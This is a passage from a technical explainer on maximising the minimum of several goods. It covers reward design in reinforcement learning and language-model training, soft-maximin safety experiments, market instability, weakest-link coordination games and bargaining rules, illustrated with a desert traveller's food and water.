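maximise t, subject to t ≤ x and t ≤ y.

To maximise the smaller of two amounts, x and y, the agent can maximise a number t that must not exceed either of them. The highest possible t is the largest minimum the agent can achieve. If x and y are weighted sums of the quantities the agent chooses, the problem is a linear programme, which software can solve quickly even with thousands of goods.

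Suppose the shop will fill a pack partly from pack A, which holds 12 days of food and 2 of water, and partly from pack D, which holds 1 day of food and 12 of water. If a fraction p comes from A and the rest from D, the traveller gets 1 + 11p days of food and 12 − 10p days of water. The minimum is highest when the two are equal, at p = 11/21, which gives about 6.8 days of each.

Solving the programme also gives a weight for each good, much like the shadow price of a floor. Here the weights are 10/21 for food and 11/21 for water. With these weights A and D both score 6.8, while B scores 5 and C scores 5.9, so no mixture can score above 6.8. A minimum is never larger than a weighted average, so no mixture can have a minimum above 6.8 either. The weights prove that the answer is right, but they don't determine how to mix the packs. An agent that knew only the weights would rate A alone as highly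 as the best mixture, even though A has only two days of water.

Finding the leximin option takes several rounds. Suppose the traveller has 12 coins, a day's worth of food, water or firewood costs one coin, and the well holds only three days of water. In the first round, the largest possible minimum is 3 days, which the software might reach with 6 days of food, 3 of water and 3 of firewood. Water cannot exceed 3, but firewood could rise to 6 without taking the others below 3. The second round therefore fixes only water and maximises the smaller of the other two, which gives 4.5 days each of food and firewood. If the software had fixed firewood as well, it would have stopped at the first allocation, which leximin ranks lower. Between rounds, the software therefore has to check how far each good at the minimum could rise.

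This method only works reliably if options can be mixed. If each good exceeded the minimum in some best option, averaging those options would raise every good above the minimum, which is already as high as possible. So at least one good must stay at the minimum in every best option. But if the only options are (4, 7) and (6, 4) and they can't be mixed, each good exceeds 4 in one of them, so there is no good to fix. The agent can instead sort the amounts in each option and compare the sorted lists.

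### Balanced options that no weighted sum selects

Suppose pack C held 3.5 days of water instead of 4, and the shop sold only whole packs. If a day of water counts as w days of food, C beats A only when w is above 2.67 and beats B only when w is below 2. So no weighted sum ranks C first, even though neither A nor B has more of both goods than C.

Chebyshev scalarisation can select C. The designer chooses an ideal point, such as the best available amount of each good, which here is 12 food and 5 water. The agent calculates how far each option falls short of the ideal in each good, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. The shortfalls in food and water are (0, 3) for A, (7, 0) for B and (4, 1.5) for C. With a weight of 1 on food and 2 on water, the largest weighted shortfalls are 6 for A, 7 for B and 4 for C, so the agent picks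 C.

The same method can reach any Pareto optimum that falls short of the ideal in every good. If each weight is 1 divided by the option's own shortfall in that good, all its weighted shortfalls equal 1. An option whose largest weighted shortfall was below 1 would be better in every good, and no option can be better than a Pareto optimum in every good. A weighted minimum has a similar advantage. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that changing its weights moves the solution along the boundary of what is achievable, while a weighted sum gives no direct control over how much of each good the agent gets.

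If the weights are equal and the ideal point has the same number for both goods, as in (12, 12), Chebyshev scalarisation is the same as maximising the strict minimum. If the ideal point is (12, 5) instead, the scores are 3, 7 and 4, and the agent picks A. Choosing the ideal point is therefore another way of setting the scales, and it has the familiar drawback that the scales change when the best available options change.

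### What a single reward can express

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from experience which actions bring the most reward. The designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, or state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and may involve chance. The return is the total reward over time, where a reward t steps ahead is usually multiplied by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1, so that earlier rewards count for more. Ordinary training looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

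With several goods there is a reward function, and so an expected return, for each. It would be convenient to replace them all with a single reward function that made the agent maximise the minimum. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that this is almost never possible if the new reward has to rank every policy as the minimum of the expected returns does. Their first theorem says that if any single reward reproduces the ranking given by an objective of this kind, some weighted sum of the original rewards does so too. As a corollary, no single reward reproduces the minimum's ranking unless one good has the lowest expected return under every policy. In that case, the agent can simply maximise that good. (There is another exception, which the corollary overlooks. If one reward is always twice the other, and returns can be negative as well as positive,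 neither good is always lowest, but either reward alone gives the right ranking.)

A single reward cannot always replace the minimum as an objective. Suppose that each time a traveller visits an oasis, they can pick up a day's food or a day's water. If they take food with probability p, they average p days of food and 1 − p days of water per visit, and the smaller of these is highest when p is a half. A single reward that gives r for food and s for water averages pr + (1 − p)s. This is a straight line in p, so it is highest at one end or the same everywhere, and cannot peak at a half.

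The general proof extends this idea, using the fact that a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. If a single reward's return depends only on the returns for the separate goods, that return must be a weighted sum of them. Skalse and Abate describe the theorem as a counterpart of Harsanyi's, although it needs its own proof because an agent's policies can produce only some of the possible lotteries over outcomes. They show that lexicographic priorities and floors on expected returns also have no equivalent single reward, except in a few trivial cases.

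Skalse and Abate explain the result intuitively by observing that the best action can depend on what the agent has already collected. A traveller with four days of food and no water should take water, but an ordinary reward function gives the same reward for food at the oasis whatever is in the pack. The theorem is about the minimum of expectations, but this explanation fits the expected minimum better. Over ten visits, a traveller who tosses a coin each time to choose between food and water averages five days of each, and no policy has a higher minimum of expectations. Objectives of this type generally have a best policy that ignores the past, a fact that Park and colleagues rely on. But the coin-tosser usually ends up with more of one good than the other, so the expected minimum is only about 3.8. A traveller who remembers what is in the pack can alternate and always leave with five days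 of each.

Memory can also get around the problem for the expected minimum. If the state includes the running totals, the designer can reward the agent for each increase in the minimum. The first day of food brings no reward, the first day of water then brings a reward of 1, and so on. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final minimum. This is consistent with the theorem, which requires the states to stay the same. But it gives the agent a larger problem to learn. Ten visits to the oasis allow 66 pairs of running totals, and the number grows quickly with more goods.

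Diminishing returns raise the same difficulty. After nine visits that each yield one day of food, the square root of the total is 3, but rewarding the agent with the square root of each visit's yield adds up to 9. Skalse and Abate prove that if γ is at least 0.5, two rewards can rank all possible histories the same way only if one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So changing the rewards alone cannot turn a total into its square root or logarithm. They mention an exception for tree-shaped environments, where each state has only one possible history, but doubt its usefulness because the designer would need to know the environment in detail. Running totals achieve much the same thing without that knowledge, because the agent can count as it goes.

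These results are about ranking all policies, which is more demanding than making one particular policy optimal. If that policy always takes the same action in the same state, a single reward can make it optimal by giving 0 for every action the policy would take and −1 for every other action. No reward of this type can make a random mixture the only best policy, so none can single out playing rock, paper and scissors equally often.

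Skalse and Abate defend the higher standard by arguing that training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. The reward of 0 and −1 fails to do this because it penalises a harmless departure from the best policy as much as a fatal one. A designer would also need to know the best policy already to write this reward down.

### Training with weights that change

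An agent can train on a weighted sum if the weights change as it learns, although no fixed weights will work. Skalse and Abate sketch one such method for any smooth function of the expected returns. The agent calculates how much a small increase in each return would raise the function, uses these amounts as weights, improves its policy slightly and then recalculates them. Under the log-sum-exp form of the smooth minimum, an agent with returns of (8, 4) would put a weight of 0.02 on the first good and 0.98 on the second. As the second return got closer to the first, the weights would move towards 0.5 each.

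Skalse and Abate suggest a smooth minimum, which is the same weighted average that Armstrong wrote down for generosity and reading. Its score can fall when a surplus grows, so a good's marginal weight can be negative. At (9, 5), with a sharpness of 1, the marginal weight on the first good is about −0.05.

Park and colleagues work with the strict minimum of expected returns and learn the weights directly. Their method looks for the weights that make the agent's highest achievable weighted sum as low as possible. As with the mixture of packs, this lowest value equals the largest achievable minimum. The highest sum is a convex function of the weights, so a method that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck at a point that is lower than its neighbours but not the lowest overall.

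Maximising a weighted sum of the goods can lead to a bad policy even when the weights are right. In an example that Park and colleagues analyse, an agent repeatedly chooses among three actions with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The best weights are a half each, which give the first two actions a score of 1.5 and the third a score of 1. An agent that maximises the weighted sum could take the first action every time and never get any of the second good. The policy with the largest minimum chooses between the first two actions with equal probability, for an average of 1.5 of each good per step.

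Their solution is to add a small bonus for unpredictability, known as entropy regularisation. The agent then divides its choices evenly between actions with equal scores. If the bonus has strength α, the agent takes each of the first two actions with probability 1/(2 + e^(−1/(2α))). At α = 0.5, it takes each of these 42% of the time and the third action 16% of the time, and receives an average of 1.42 of each good. At α = 0.1, it almost never takes the third action. Park and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that needs no prior model of the environment, and report that it reaches a higher minimum than earlier methods on their test problems.

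As with the repeated coin tosses, choosing at random between the first two actions suits only an agent that can store the goods. An agent that needs both goods at every step should take the third action.

Later work deals with many more objectives. In *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that distributes benefits, such as disaster relief, among overlapping groups of people. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics define over a million combined groups, too many to give each its own weight. Their method is a repeated game in which a regulator looks for the group that is doing worst and a learner adjusts its policy in response. The regulator needs an efficient way to find that group, but does not have to list every group. For large environments, they guarantee fast convergence only when the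 groups have a suitable structure, as these combined groups do. Their simpler algorithm for arbitrary groups lacks that guarantee but worked well in their experiments on artificial networks.

The game produces a mixture of policies, and any one of them may treat some group very badly. If one policy gives two groups (10, 0) and another gives them (0, 10), an even mixture gives each group 5 on average, which meets a floor of 4, even though each policy leaves one group with nothing. Eaton and colleagues suggest counting only the shortfalls, so that a surplus under one policy cannot cancel a shortfall under another. Each group's average shortfall in this example is then 2, so the mixture fails to meet the floor. The shortfalls are calculated from each policy's average results, so bad luck could still leave a group short on a particular occasion.

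In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) train a single network to produce a range of policies, so that users can choose after training how much priority the worst-off objective gets. They use a generalised Gini function, which sorts the amounts and gives the smallest the most weight. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the traveller's original packs score 5 for A, 5 for B and 5.2 for C. For two goods, this score equals 0.4 times the minimum plus 0.3 times the sum, so a large enough surplus still makes up for any shortage. Siddique and colleagues also show that policies can be fairer if they keep track of the rewards so far or choose partly at random, as the travellers at the oasis did.

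### Early experiments with soft maximin

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) tested whether an agent could learn to balance a task against safety by maximising a sum with sharply diminishing returns. Their paper, *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, used four small grid worlds from earlier research. In each, the agent receives one signal for doing the task and another, the alignment signal, for avoiding side effects.

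In BreakableBottles, the agent carries bottles along a corridor. It can hold two at a time, but then has a 10% chance of dropping one on each square, and a dropped bottle breaks. UnbreakableBottles is the same except that the agent can pick up dropped bottles. In Sokoban, the agent has to move a box out of its way, and the quickest method is to push the box into a corner where nobody can retrieve it. In Doors, the agent can take a ten-step detour, go through the doors in six steps and leave them open, or go through in eight steps and close them behind it.

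The most successful new function, SFELLA, replaces each value x with ln(x + 1) if x is positive and with 1 − e^(−x) otherwise, then adds the results. Losses therefore count for much more than gains, but large gains still matter. The main alternative was a threshold method, which first brings the alignment signal up to a required level and then maximises performance on the task. Smith and colleagues also tested a plain sum, and repeated the experiments with one of the two signals multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 100. The table shows average scores (higher is better) over 5,000 rounds of learning, with 100 repetitions.

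| Environment | SFELLA | Threshold method | Plain sum | Sum with alignment × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 6.54 | 1.81 | 1.48 | 6.05 |
| UnbreakableBottles | 27.99 | 27.09 | 28.76 | 27.42 |
| Doors | 4.38 | 3.87 | −0.47 | 3.95 |
| Sokoban | −10.29 | 10.76 | −14.97 | 10.86 |

SFELLA scored higher than the threshold method in three environments and far lower in Sokoban. These scores cover performance during learning, and by the end of training there was very little difference between the threshold method and the best of the new functions. Learning speed still matters if an agent has to learn in the real world, where mistakes made during training cause real damage.

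The threshold method fell furthest behind in BreakableBottles because its progress on the task was slow and uneven while it was still learning to meet the safety requirement. An agent that explores at random often drops bottles, so every way of finishing the task can look too dangerous, and the method gives no reward for finishing when safety is below the threshold. SFELLA always gives some credit for progress on both the task and safety. To test this explanation, Smith and colleagues made SFELLA less smooth by rounding the alignment values before applying the function. Its score in BreakableBottles was 6.61 with steps of 0.01, 4.08 with steps of 1, and 1.39 with steps of 100.

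The results also depended on where Smith and colleagues applied the function. In the main experiment, they applied it to the agent's estimates of the total future reward from each action. When they instead applied it to each reward as it arrived, SFELLA lost its advantage in BreakableBottles and did much worse than the threshold method in Doors. Applying the function to a total is different from applying it to each reward and adding the results, and they found that the two methods also lead to different speeds of learning.

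The results are weaker evidence for soft maximin than they first appear. SFELLA was very sensitive to the scale of the alignment signal. Multiplying the signal by 10 raised SFELLA's score in Sokoban from −10.29 to 10.92, but multiplying it by 100 reduced its score in BreakableBottles from 6.54 to −3.49. A plain sum with the alignment signal multiplied by 100 beat the threshold method's original score in all four environments, though only narrowly in three. This is less surprising because the score Smith and colleagues used is itself a weighted sum, in which a unit of alignment is worth between 10 and 50 units of performance. An agent that adds the two signals with roughly the right weights is therefore pursuing almost exactly what the score measures.

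### Rewards for language models

Developers often train language models on several goals at once, such as accuracy, brevity and safety. In this kind of training, the model writes a complete response, a program or another model scores it on each goal, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Since the whole response counts as one action, the reward can be any function of its scores, including their minimum. Skalse and Abate's theorem therefore does not prevent developers from maximising the expected minimum, which rewards balance within each response. The theorem still rules out a fixed reward for the minimum of the average scores. Under that objective, accurate but rambling answers could offset short but wrong ones.

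In *C-MORAL*, Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to drug design. They train two models with seven to eight billion parameters, small by current standards, to modify a molecule so that its weak properties improve while its good ones stay roughly the same. The properties include the ability to enter the brain and the risk of damaging the heart or liver. Limiting compensation makes sense here because a drug that fails on one property may be useless however well it does on the rest.

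Each property is first converted to a score between 0 and 1. For a property that needs to improve, the score is 0.5 at the target, close to 1 well above it and close to 0 well below it. For one that should stay the same, the score is high within a permitted range and drops quickly outside it. The reward is the geometric mean of the scores, so one very low score lowers it substantially.

During training, the model generates four molecules for each request and learns to favour those whose reward is above the average of the four. A second version of the method scores each molecule on each property separately, by how many standard deviations it is above or below the average of the four, and then combines these scores with a log-sum-exp smooth minimum. It can't use the geometric mean because below-average scores are negative.

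The table shows results for one of the models, Mistral, on tasks similar to its training data. A molecule counts as a success if every weak property improves by a required margin and every good one stays within its range. Similarity measures how much of the original structure remains.

| Training | Success | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 33.7% | 0.58 |
| Arithmetic mean | 24.2% | 0.35 |
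| Geometric mean | 39.7% | 0.58 |
| Geometric mean, rescaled scores | 48.9% | 0.59 |
| Separate comparisons, added | 9.5% | 0.28 |
| Separate comparisons, smooth minimum | 37.3% | 0.57 |
| Separate comparisons, smooth minimum, rescaled scores | 47.0% | 0.59 |

Gao and colleagues found that training on an arithmetic mean improved the easy properties, sacrificed the others, and left the model worse than it was at the start. Replacing the arithmetic mean produced most of the recovery, and putting the properties on a common scale added about nine or ten percentage points. On less familiar combinations of properties, the geometric mean with rescaled scores raised Mistral's success rate from 24.4% to 39.5%.

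Gao and colleagues attribute the arithmetic mean's failure to the shape of the available trade-offs. If the boundary of what is achievable bends inwards, towards the origin, a weighted sum is highest at one end of the boundary, as it was when pack C held 3.5 days of water. But they do not measure the boundary for their molecules, and the arithmetic mean could also have failed because some properties are easier to learn than others.

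Here too, the measure of success affects the comparison. Smith and colleagues judged their agents by a weighted sum, which favours agents that maximise a sum. Gao and colleagues count a molecule as a success only if it passes on every property, which favours a reward close to the minimum. That standard is reasonable for drugs, but the results don't show that a geometric mean is better when doing well on one goal can make up for doing badly on another. The experiments also cover only one benchmark, and the properties are computer predictions that nobody has confirmed in a laboratory.

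The version with separate comparisons has a weakness that the table doesn't show, which is that it scores each of a molecule's properties relative to the other three molecules in the group. If all four are almost equally toxic, none of them scores especially badly on toxicity, and a tiny difference in toxicity counts as much as a large difference in another property. The smooth minimum then gives the most weight to the property that is lowest relative to the group, which may not be the one furthest from its target.

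A non-linear reward doesn't always prevent results on one goal from getting worse. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, trained models to solve mathematics problems accurately, briefly and clearly. They compared nine existing ways of combining the goals, including a plain weighted sum and a smooth form of Chebyshev scalarisation. With eight of the nine, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base gave shorter and clearer but less accurate answers, and with the ninth it failed to learn. When Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained the same way, only the plain sum produced this trade-off, while smooth Chebyshev scalarisation improved results on all three goals. Accuracy fell on all but one of the models with seven or eight billion parameters.

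Lu and Jiang explain the losses with a simple rule. After a small training step of size η, the average score on a goal changes by approximately

η × the covariance between that goal's score and the combined score.

The covariance between a goal's score and the reward is positive if responses that do well on the goal also tend to get a high reward. Suppose half of a model's answers score 0.9 for accuracy and 0.2 for brevity, while the other half score 0.6 and 0.5. If the reward is the minimum of the two scores, the first kind gets 0.2 and the second gets 0.5. The covariance between accuracy and reward is then −0.0225, so training makes the second kind more common and average accuracy falls from 0.75 towards 0.6.

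In this example, maximising the minimum is supposed to lower accuracy, because brevity is scarce and accuracy is in surplus. Lu and Jiang use the term "interference" whenever some goals improve while others get worse, so a designer also needs to know which goal was scarce. If accuracy was already the weakest, further losses mean that training is failing to pursue the minimum. If it was the strongest, the designer may have chosen the wrong function or the wrong scales.

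The rule covers only the next small step and doesn't explain why the models differ. Lu and Jiang suggest that training can stall when a model gives very little probability to the response that is best overall. Such a model has few chances to learn from that response, and may settle on responses that do well on the easy goals.

They also propose a correction called COVER, which starts from a weighted sum and increases a goal's weight whenever its covariance with the training signal falls below a target. On the mathematics problems, final accuracy was 0.435 with COVER and 0.358 with the plain sum, after falling from its peak by 0.101 and 0.149 respectively. On a programming benchmark, the pass rate fell by 0.090 with COVER and 0.141 with the plain sum. On easier mathematics problems, where the plain sum already improved every goal, COVER finished no more than 0.02 below the plain sum on any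 goal.

Unlike the minimum, COVER responds to whether training is raising or lowering a goal and ignores the goal's current level, so it would protect a goal with a large surplus as readily as one with a shortage. That suits a designer who wants no goal to get worse during training. A designer who wants to raise the weakest goal, even if the others fall somewhat, still needs a function that depends on the levels.

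## Trading, bargaining and cooperating with other agents

An agent that maximises the minimum often has a surplus that is worth nothing to it but may be worth a lot to another agent. It can sell this surplus, but it will accept almost any price.

### Selling a surplus

Suppose the desert traveller holds ten days of food and two of water, (10, 2), and meets a merchant who holds (2, 10). The merchant can resell either good at the same price, so he values his holdings by their total. He makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of 0.01 days of water for 7.99 days of food. The traveller accepts because the deal leaves her with (2.01, 2.01), which raises her minimum from 2 to 2.01. The merchant now has (9.99, 9.99), and his total has risen from 12 to 19.98.

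Anyone who faces a final offer from someone who knows their preferences can end up barely better off than if they had refused. Maximising the strict minimum makes this worse because a traveller who refuses keeps a surplus that adds nothing to their score. A traveller who maximised the product of the two goods would start with a score of 20 and reject any deal that lowered it. The merchant's best offer would then leave the traveller about 4.47 days of each good and bring the merchant's total to only 15.06.

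The merchant's ignorance can therefore protect the traveller. If the merchant can't tell which of these two objectives the traveller has, the harsh offer may be refused, though it gains the merchant 7.98 if accepted. The milder offer gains about 3.06 and would be accepted under either objective. The merchant does better with the milder offer if the chance that the traveller maximises the minimum is below about 38%.

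Rival merchants protect the traveller more reliably. A second merchant with the same stock could offer 0.02 days of water for 7.98 of food and still make a large profit. Each merchant has a reason to outbid the other until both are offering a day of water for a day of food, when neither gains from the trade. The traveller then swaps four days of food for four of water, the best deal any merchant would accept, and has six days of each.

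The traveller could also get (6, 6), or very nearly, by making the final offer. The traveller can also gain bargaining power by committing to refuse bad deals. If the merchant knows that the traveller will reject anything below (4, 4), the merchant does best to offer exactly that, and still ends with a total of 16. But a merchant who doesn't believe the commitment may offer less, and the traveller will then refuse and set out with two days of water.

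### Markets where everyone maximises a minimum

Competition protects a trader less when the other traders also maximise the minimum. Suppose half the people in a large market hold 12 days of food and 2 of water, and the other half hold 2 days of food and 10 of water. There is more food than water in total, and nobody wants more food than water. Some food therefore stays unsold at any price above zero, so its price falls to zero. The people with 12 days of food get nothing for their surplus and still have a minimum of 2, while the others take the free food and raise their minimum to 10.

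The first group could reverse this by destroying some of its food. If each member threw away 2.01 days' worth, food would become scarcer than water, and the price of water would fall to zero instead. They would then have 9.99 days of each good and the others would have 2. A single trader in a large market can't do this, but a group acting together could.

With three goods, prices may never settle. In the standard theory of markets, the price of a good rises when people want to buy more than there is and falls when they want to buy less. Economists had hoped this process would generally lead to an equilibrium, where supply equals demand for every good. Scarf (1960), in *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium*, gave a counterexample with three consumers who each maximise a minimum.

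In the example, Ana owns one unit of food and maximises min(food, water). Ben owns one unit of water and maximises min(water, firewood). Cara owns one unit of firewood and maximises min(firewood, food). At equal prices, each of them sells half of what they own and buys half a unit of the other good they want, and the market is in equilibrium.

Now suppose that food costs 2 while water and firewood cost 1. Each consumer buys equal amounts of two goods, so the quantity of each is the consumer's income divided by the sum of the two prices.

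| | Income | Food | Water | Firewood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Cara | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Total wanted | | 1 | 7/6 | 5/6 |

Although food is too expensive, people want exactly as much of it as there is, so its price doesn't fall yet. Ana has become richer and wants more water, so the price of water rises. Cara has become poorer and wants less firewood, so the price of firewood falls. Once water costs more than firewood, demand for food drops and its price starts to fall. Water becomes the expensive good next, then firewood, then food again.

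To prove that this never ends, Scarf assumes that each good's price changes at a rate equal to the shortage of that good. He then shows that the sum of the squares of the prices and the product of the prices both stay constant. If the prices start at 2, 1 and 1, their squares add up to 6 and their product is 2. Equal prices whose squares add up to 6 would be about 1.41 each, and their product would be about 2.83. The prices therefore can't reach equilibrium, or even get steadily closer to it.

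Scarf also constructs unstable markets in which consumers have smooth preferences, equivalent to weighted power means with r below −1, so the instability doesn't depend on the kink in the minimum. When r is −3, for example, the equilibrium is unstable if each consumer, at equal prices, wants more than twice as much of the good they own as of the other good. If they want the two in equal amounts, as in the original example, Scarf's formula implies that prices return to equilibrium after a small disturbance as long as consumers are at all willing to substitute one good for the other. Prices also settle in markets with only two goods, and in markets where a rise in the price of one good always increases the demand for every other.

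Scarf was unsure whether real markets might be unstable in this way, the assumed process of price adjustment might be wrong, or people's preferences might be less complementary than his example requires. Kumar and Shubik (2004), in *Variations on the Theme of Scarf's Counter-Example*, give some support to the second possibility, since they find that the same equilibrium can be unstable under one adjustment process and stable under another. But cycles also occurred in laboratory markets based on Scarf's example, in which people traded by making and accepting offers. *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004) reports that average prices circled the equilibrium in the predicted direction when the model predicted cycles, and converged when it predicted convergence.

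### When the lowest contribution counts

Several agents can also share a result that depends on whichever of them contributes least. Neighbours who each maintain a stretch of the same dike are protected only up to the height of its lowest point. Economists call such situations weakest-link games. They are difficult because raising one's own stretch is expensive and achieves nothing unless everyone else's is at least as high.

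The classic experiments come from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes the design. Groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates at Texas A&M University chose an effort from 1 to 7 in each round without communicating, and then learned the lowest effort in the group. Each earned, in dollars,

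0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

Players earned $1.30 each if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 each if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 when another chose 1 earned $0.10. Everyone choosing the same effort is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own choice. There are seven such equilibria, and all the players prefer the one where everyone chooses 7.

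The large groups nevertheless ended up near the lowest effort. Their first choices varied widely, but by the tenth round 72% of the students were choosing an effort of 1. The experimenters then removed the cost of effort for some of these groups. In the first round without the cost, 84% chose 7, and by the fifth round 96% did. When the experimenters brought the cost back, 84% fell to an effort of 1 within five rounds, even though they had just seen one another succeed.

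In pairs that stayed together, 90% of the students reached an effort of 7 within seven rounds. When the pairs changed every round, effort showed no clear trend.

A simplified choice between 7 and 1 shows why group size matters. Choosing 1 earns $0.70 for certain. Choosing 7 earns $1.30 if everyone else does too and $0.10 otherwise, so it pays more on average only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above one half. With one partner, that partner only has to be slightly more likely than not to choose 7. With 15 others who choose independently, each has to choose 7 with a probability of more than about 95%. The students in large groups may have understood the game and lowered their effort because they doubted that all the others would keep theirs up. Their behaviour when effort cost nothing supports this reading.

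Crawford reports that Isaac and colleagues obtained similar results in a game of the same type. He also describes a variant with groups of nine, where earnings depended on the group's median effort and on how close each player was to it. These groups settled at their first-round median. One player's low effort couldn't bring down the whole group's effort, but groups that started at a middling level stayed there.

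The results are also relevant to teams of agents that share a minimum as their objective. If the agents care only about the lowest contribution, they are like the students who paid nothing for effort, and contributing the maximum can never harm them. Problems arise when contributing also uses up resources the agent values, such as time or computing power. A designer can then reduce the resources needed, keep teams small and stable, or make each agent's reward depend on fewer of the others.

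Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 language models on a similar game. The models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and had between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters. Ten players in two groups of five chose an effort from 0 to 10 in each of five rounds, and each earned twice the lowest effort across both groups minus their own effort. The lowest effort therefore had twice the weight of a player's own effort, as it did for the students.

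The models did much better than the students had. About 64% of their play was close to the best joint outcome, making this the easiest of six games for them. The figure was 0.5% in a game about sharing a common resource, where each player gains by taking more regardless of what the others do. Kumar and colleagues also had teams of models analyse data and write scientific reports under a shared budget. Models that had made more effort in the weakest-link game produced more accurate reports, even after allowing for differences in general ability.

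This doesn't show that language models have solved the problem that defeated the students. Copies of one model are likely to reason alike, so each can expect the others to choose as it does. The game is also famous enough to appear in their training data. Agents from different developers might find it harder to trust one another to make an effort.

### Dividing the gains from an agreement

Two parties that can both gain from a deal still have to agree on how to share the gains. Suppose one can gain up to 10 and the other up to 4, and they can reach any pair of gains (x, y) on the line x/10 + y/4 = 1. If they fail to agree, both gain nothing. Of three well-known rules for dividing the gains, two maximise a minimum across the parties.

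| Rule | Maximises | Result | Condition it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | min(x, y) | (2.86, 2.86) | independence of units |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | min(x/10, y/4) | (5, 2) | independence of irrelevant alternatives |
| Nash | xy | (5, 2) | individual monotonicity |

Suppose one party to a bargain could gain at most 10 and the other at most 4, and each unit the second party gains reduces the first party's gain by 2.5. The egalitarian rule gives both parties the same gain, which is 1/(1/10 + 1/4), or about 2.86. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, from *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975), gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get, which in this case is half. John Nash's 1950 rule maximises the product of the gains.

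Rachmilevitch's *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* sets out the conditions behind each rule. All three rules choose an outcome that the parties cannot both improve on, and treat the parties equally when their positions are symmetrical. The rules differ on the three conditions in the last column of the table.

Independence of units means that changing the scale on which we measure one party's gains should not change the deal. If we double the numbers for the second party, the line becomes x/10 + y/8 = 1 and the egalitarian rule gives each party 4.44. In the original units that is (4.44, 2.22), so the first party has gained at the second's expense only because we changed the scale. The other two rules still lead to (5, 2) in the original units. The egalitarian rule, like any rule that maximises a strict minimum, requires comparable scales.

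This condition also explains why Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule agree here. If we divide each party's gains by its maximum gain, we get the symmetrical line x + y = 1. Any rule that treats the parties equally and wastes nothing must choose (1/2, 1/2) on this line, which is (5, 2) in the original units. The same argument works for every straight line between the two parties' best outcomes.

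The two rules select different outcomes if a cap limits the first party's gain to 7.5, an example rescaled from Rachmilevitch. Nash's rule still selects (5, 2), which remains available. But the first party's best outcome is now 7.5, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule maximises min(x/7.5, y/4) and selects about (4.29, 2.29). The cap removes only options that neither rule had chosen, yet it reduces the first party's gain under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule by 0.71. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, removing such options should make no difference.

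Whether this is a fault is debatable. The first party has lost some of its best prospects, and some people would expect that to weaken its claim.

Individual monotonicity requires that a party not lose from a change in the available deals if the other party's maximum gain stays the same and, for every amount the other party might get, the first party's best possible gain is at least as high as before. Suppose two parties can choose (10, 0), (0, 10) or (7.5, 7.5), or any lottery among them. All three rules select (7.5, 7.5). If (10, 7) then replaces (7.5, 7.5), the second party can get at least as much as before at every level of gain for the first. But Nash's rule now selects (10, 7), because its product of 70 is the highest available, and the second party's gain falls from 7.5 to 7. The other two rules raise both parties' gains to about 7.69.

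Rachmilevitch describes a family of rules, due to Joel Sobel, that connects these solutions to the power means. We divide each party's gain by the most it could gain, then maximise the power mean of the results with exponent r. As r approaches zero, this becomes Nash's rule, and as r goes to minus infinity, it becomes the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. Without the division, the limit at minus infinity is the egalitarian rule.

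The parties could also toss a coin and let the winner choose its favourite deal. In the original example, this would give them (10, 0) or (0, 4), for an average of (5, 2). Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule never give either party less than it would expect from such a toss. The egalitarian rule sometimes does, and here it gives the first party 2.86 instead of 5. That party would have good reason to prefer the coin if the numbers measure how it values risky prospects.

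With three or more parties, giving everyone the same fraction of the most they could get can be wasteful. Suppose A and B have to share one unit between them, while C can have a unit of something that neither of them wants. Equal fractions would give each party half a unit, although C could have a whole unit without leaving A or B with less. *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) extends the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule to any number of parties by applying leximin to the fractions. A and B then get half a unit each, and C gets a whole unit.

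The traveller and the merchant could use any of these rules in place of a final offer. An efficient deal leaves the traveller with equal amounts of food and water, since the merchant has a use for any surplus. If the traveller's minimum rises by g, the merchant's total rises by 8 − 2g, so the trade-off is again a straight line. The traveller's largest possible gain is 4. Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule both give the traveller half of that, so the traveller ends with (4, 4) and the merchant with (8, 8). The egalitarian rule raises both scores by 2.67 and leaves the traveller with about (4.67, 4.67). The extra 0.67 depends on treating a unit of the traveller's minimum as equal to a unit of the merchant's total. If the merchant counted the average of the two goods instead of their sum, the egalitarian rule would also lead to (4, 4).

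## Testing the objective for missing goods and measurement error

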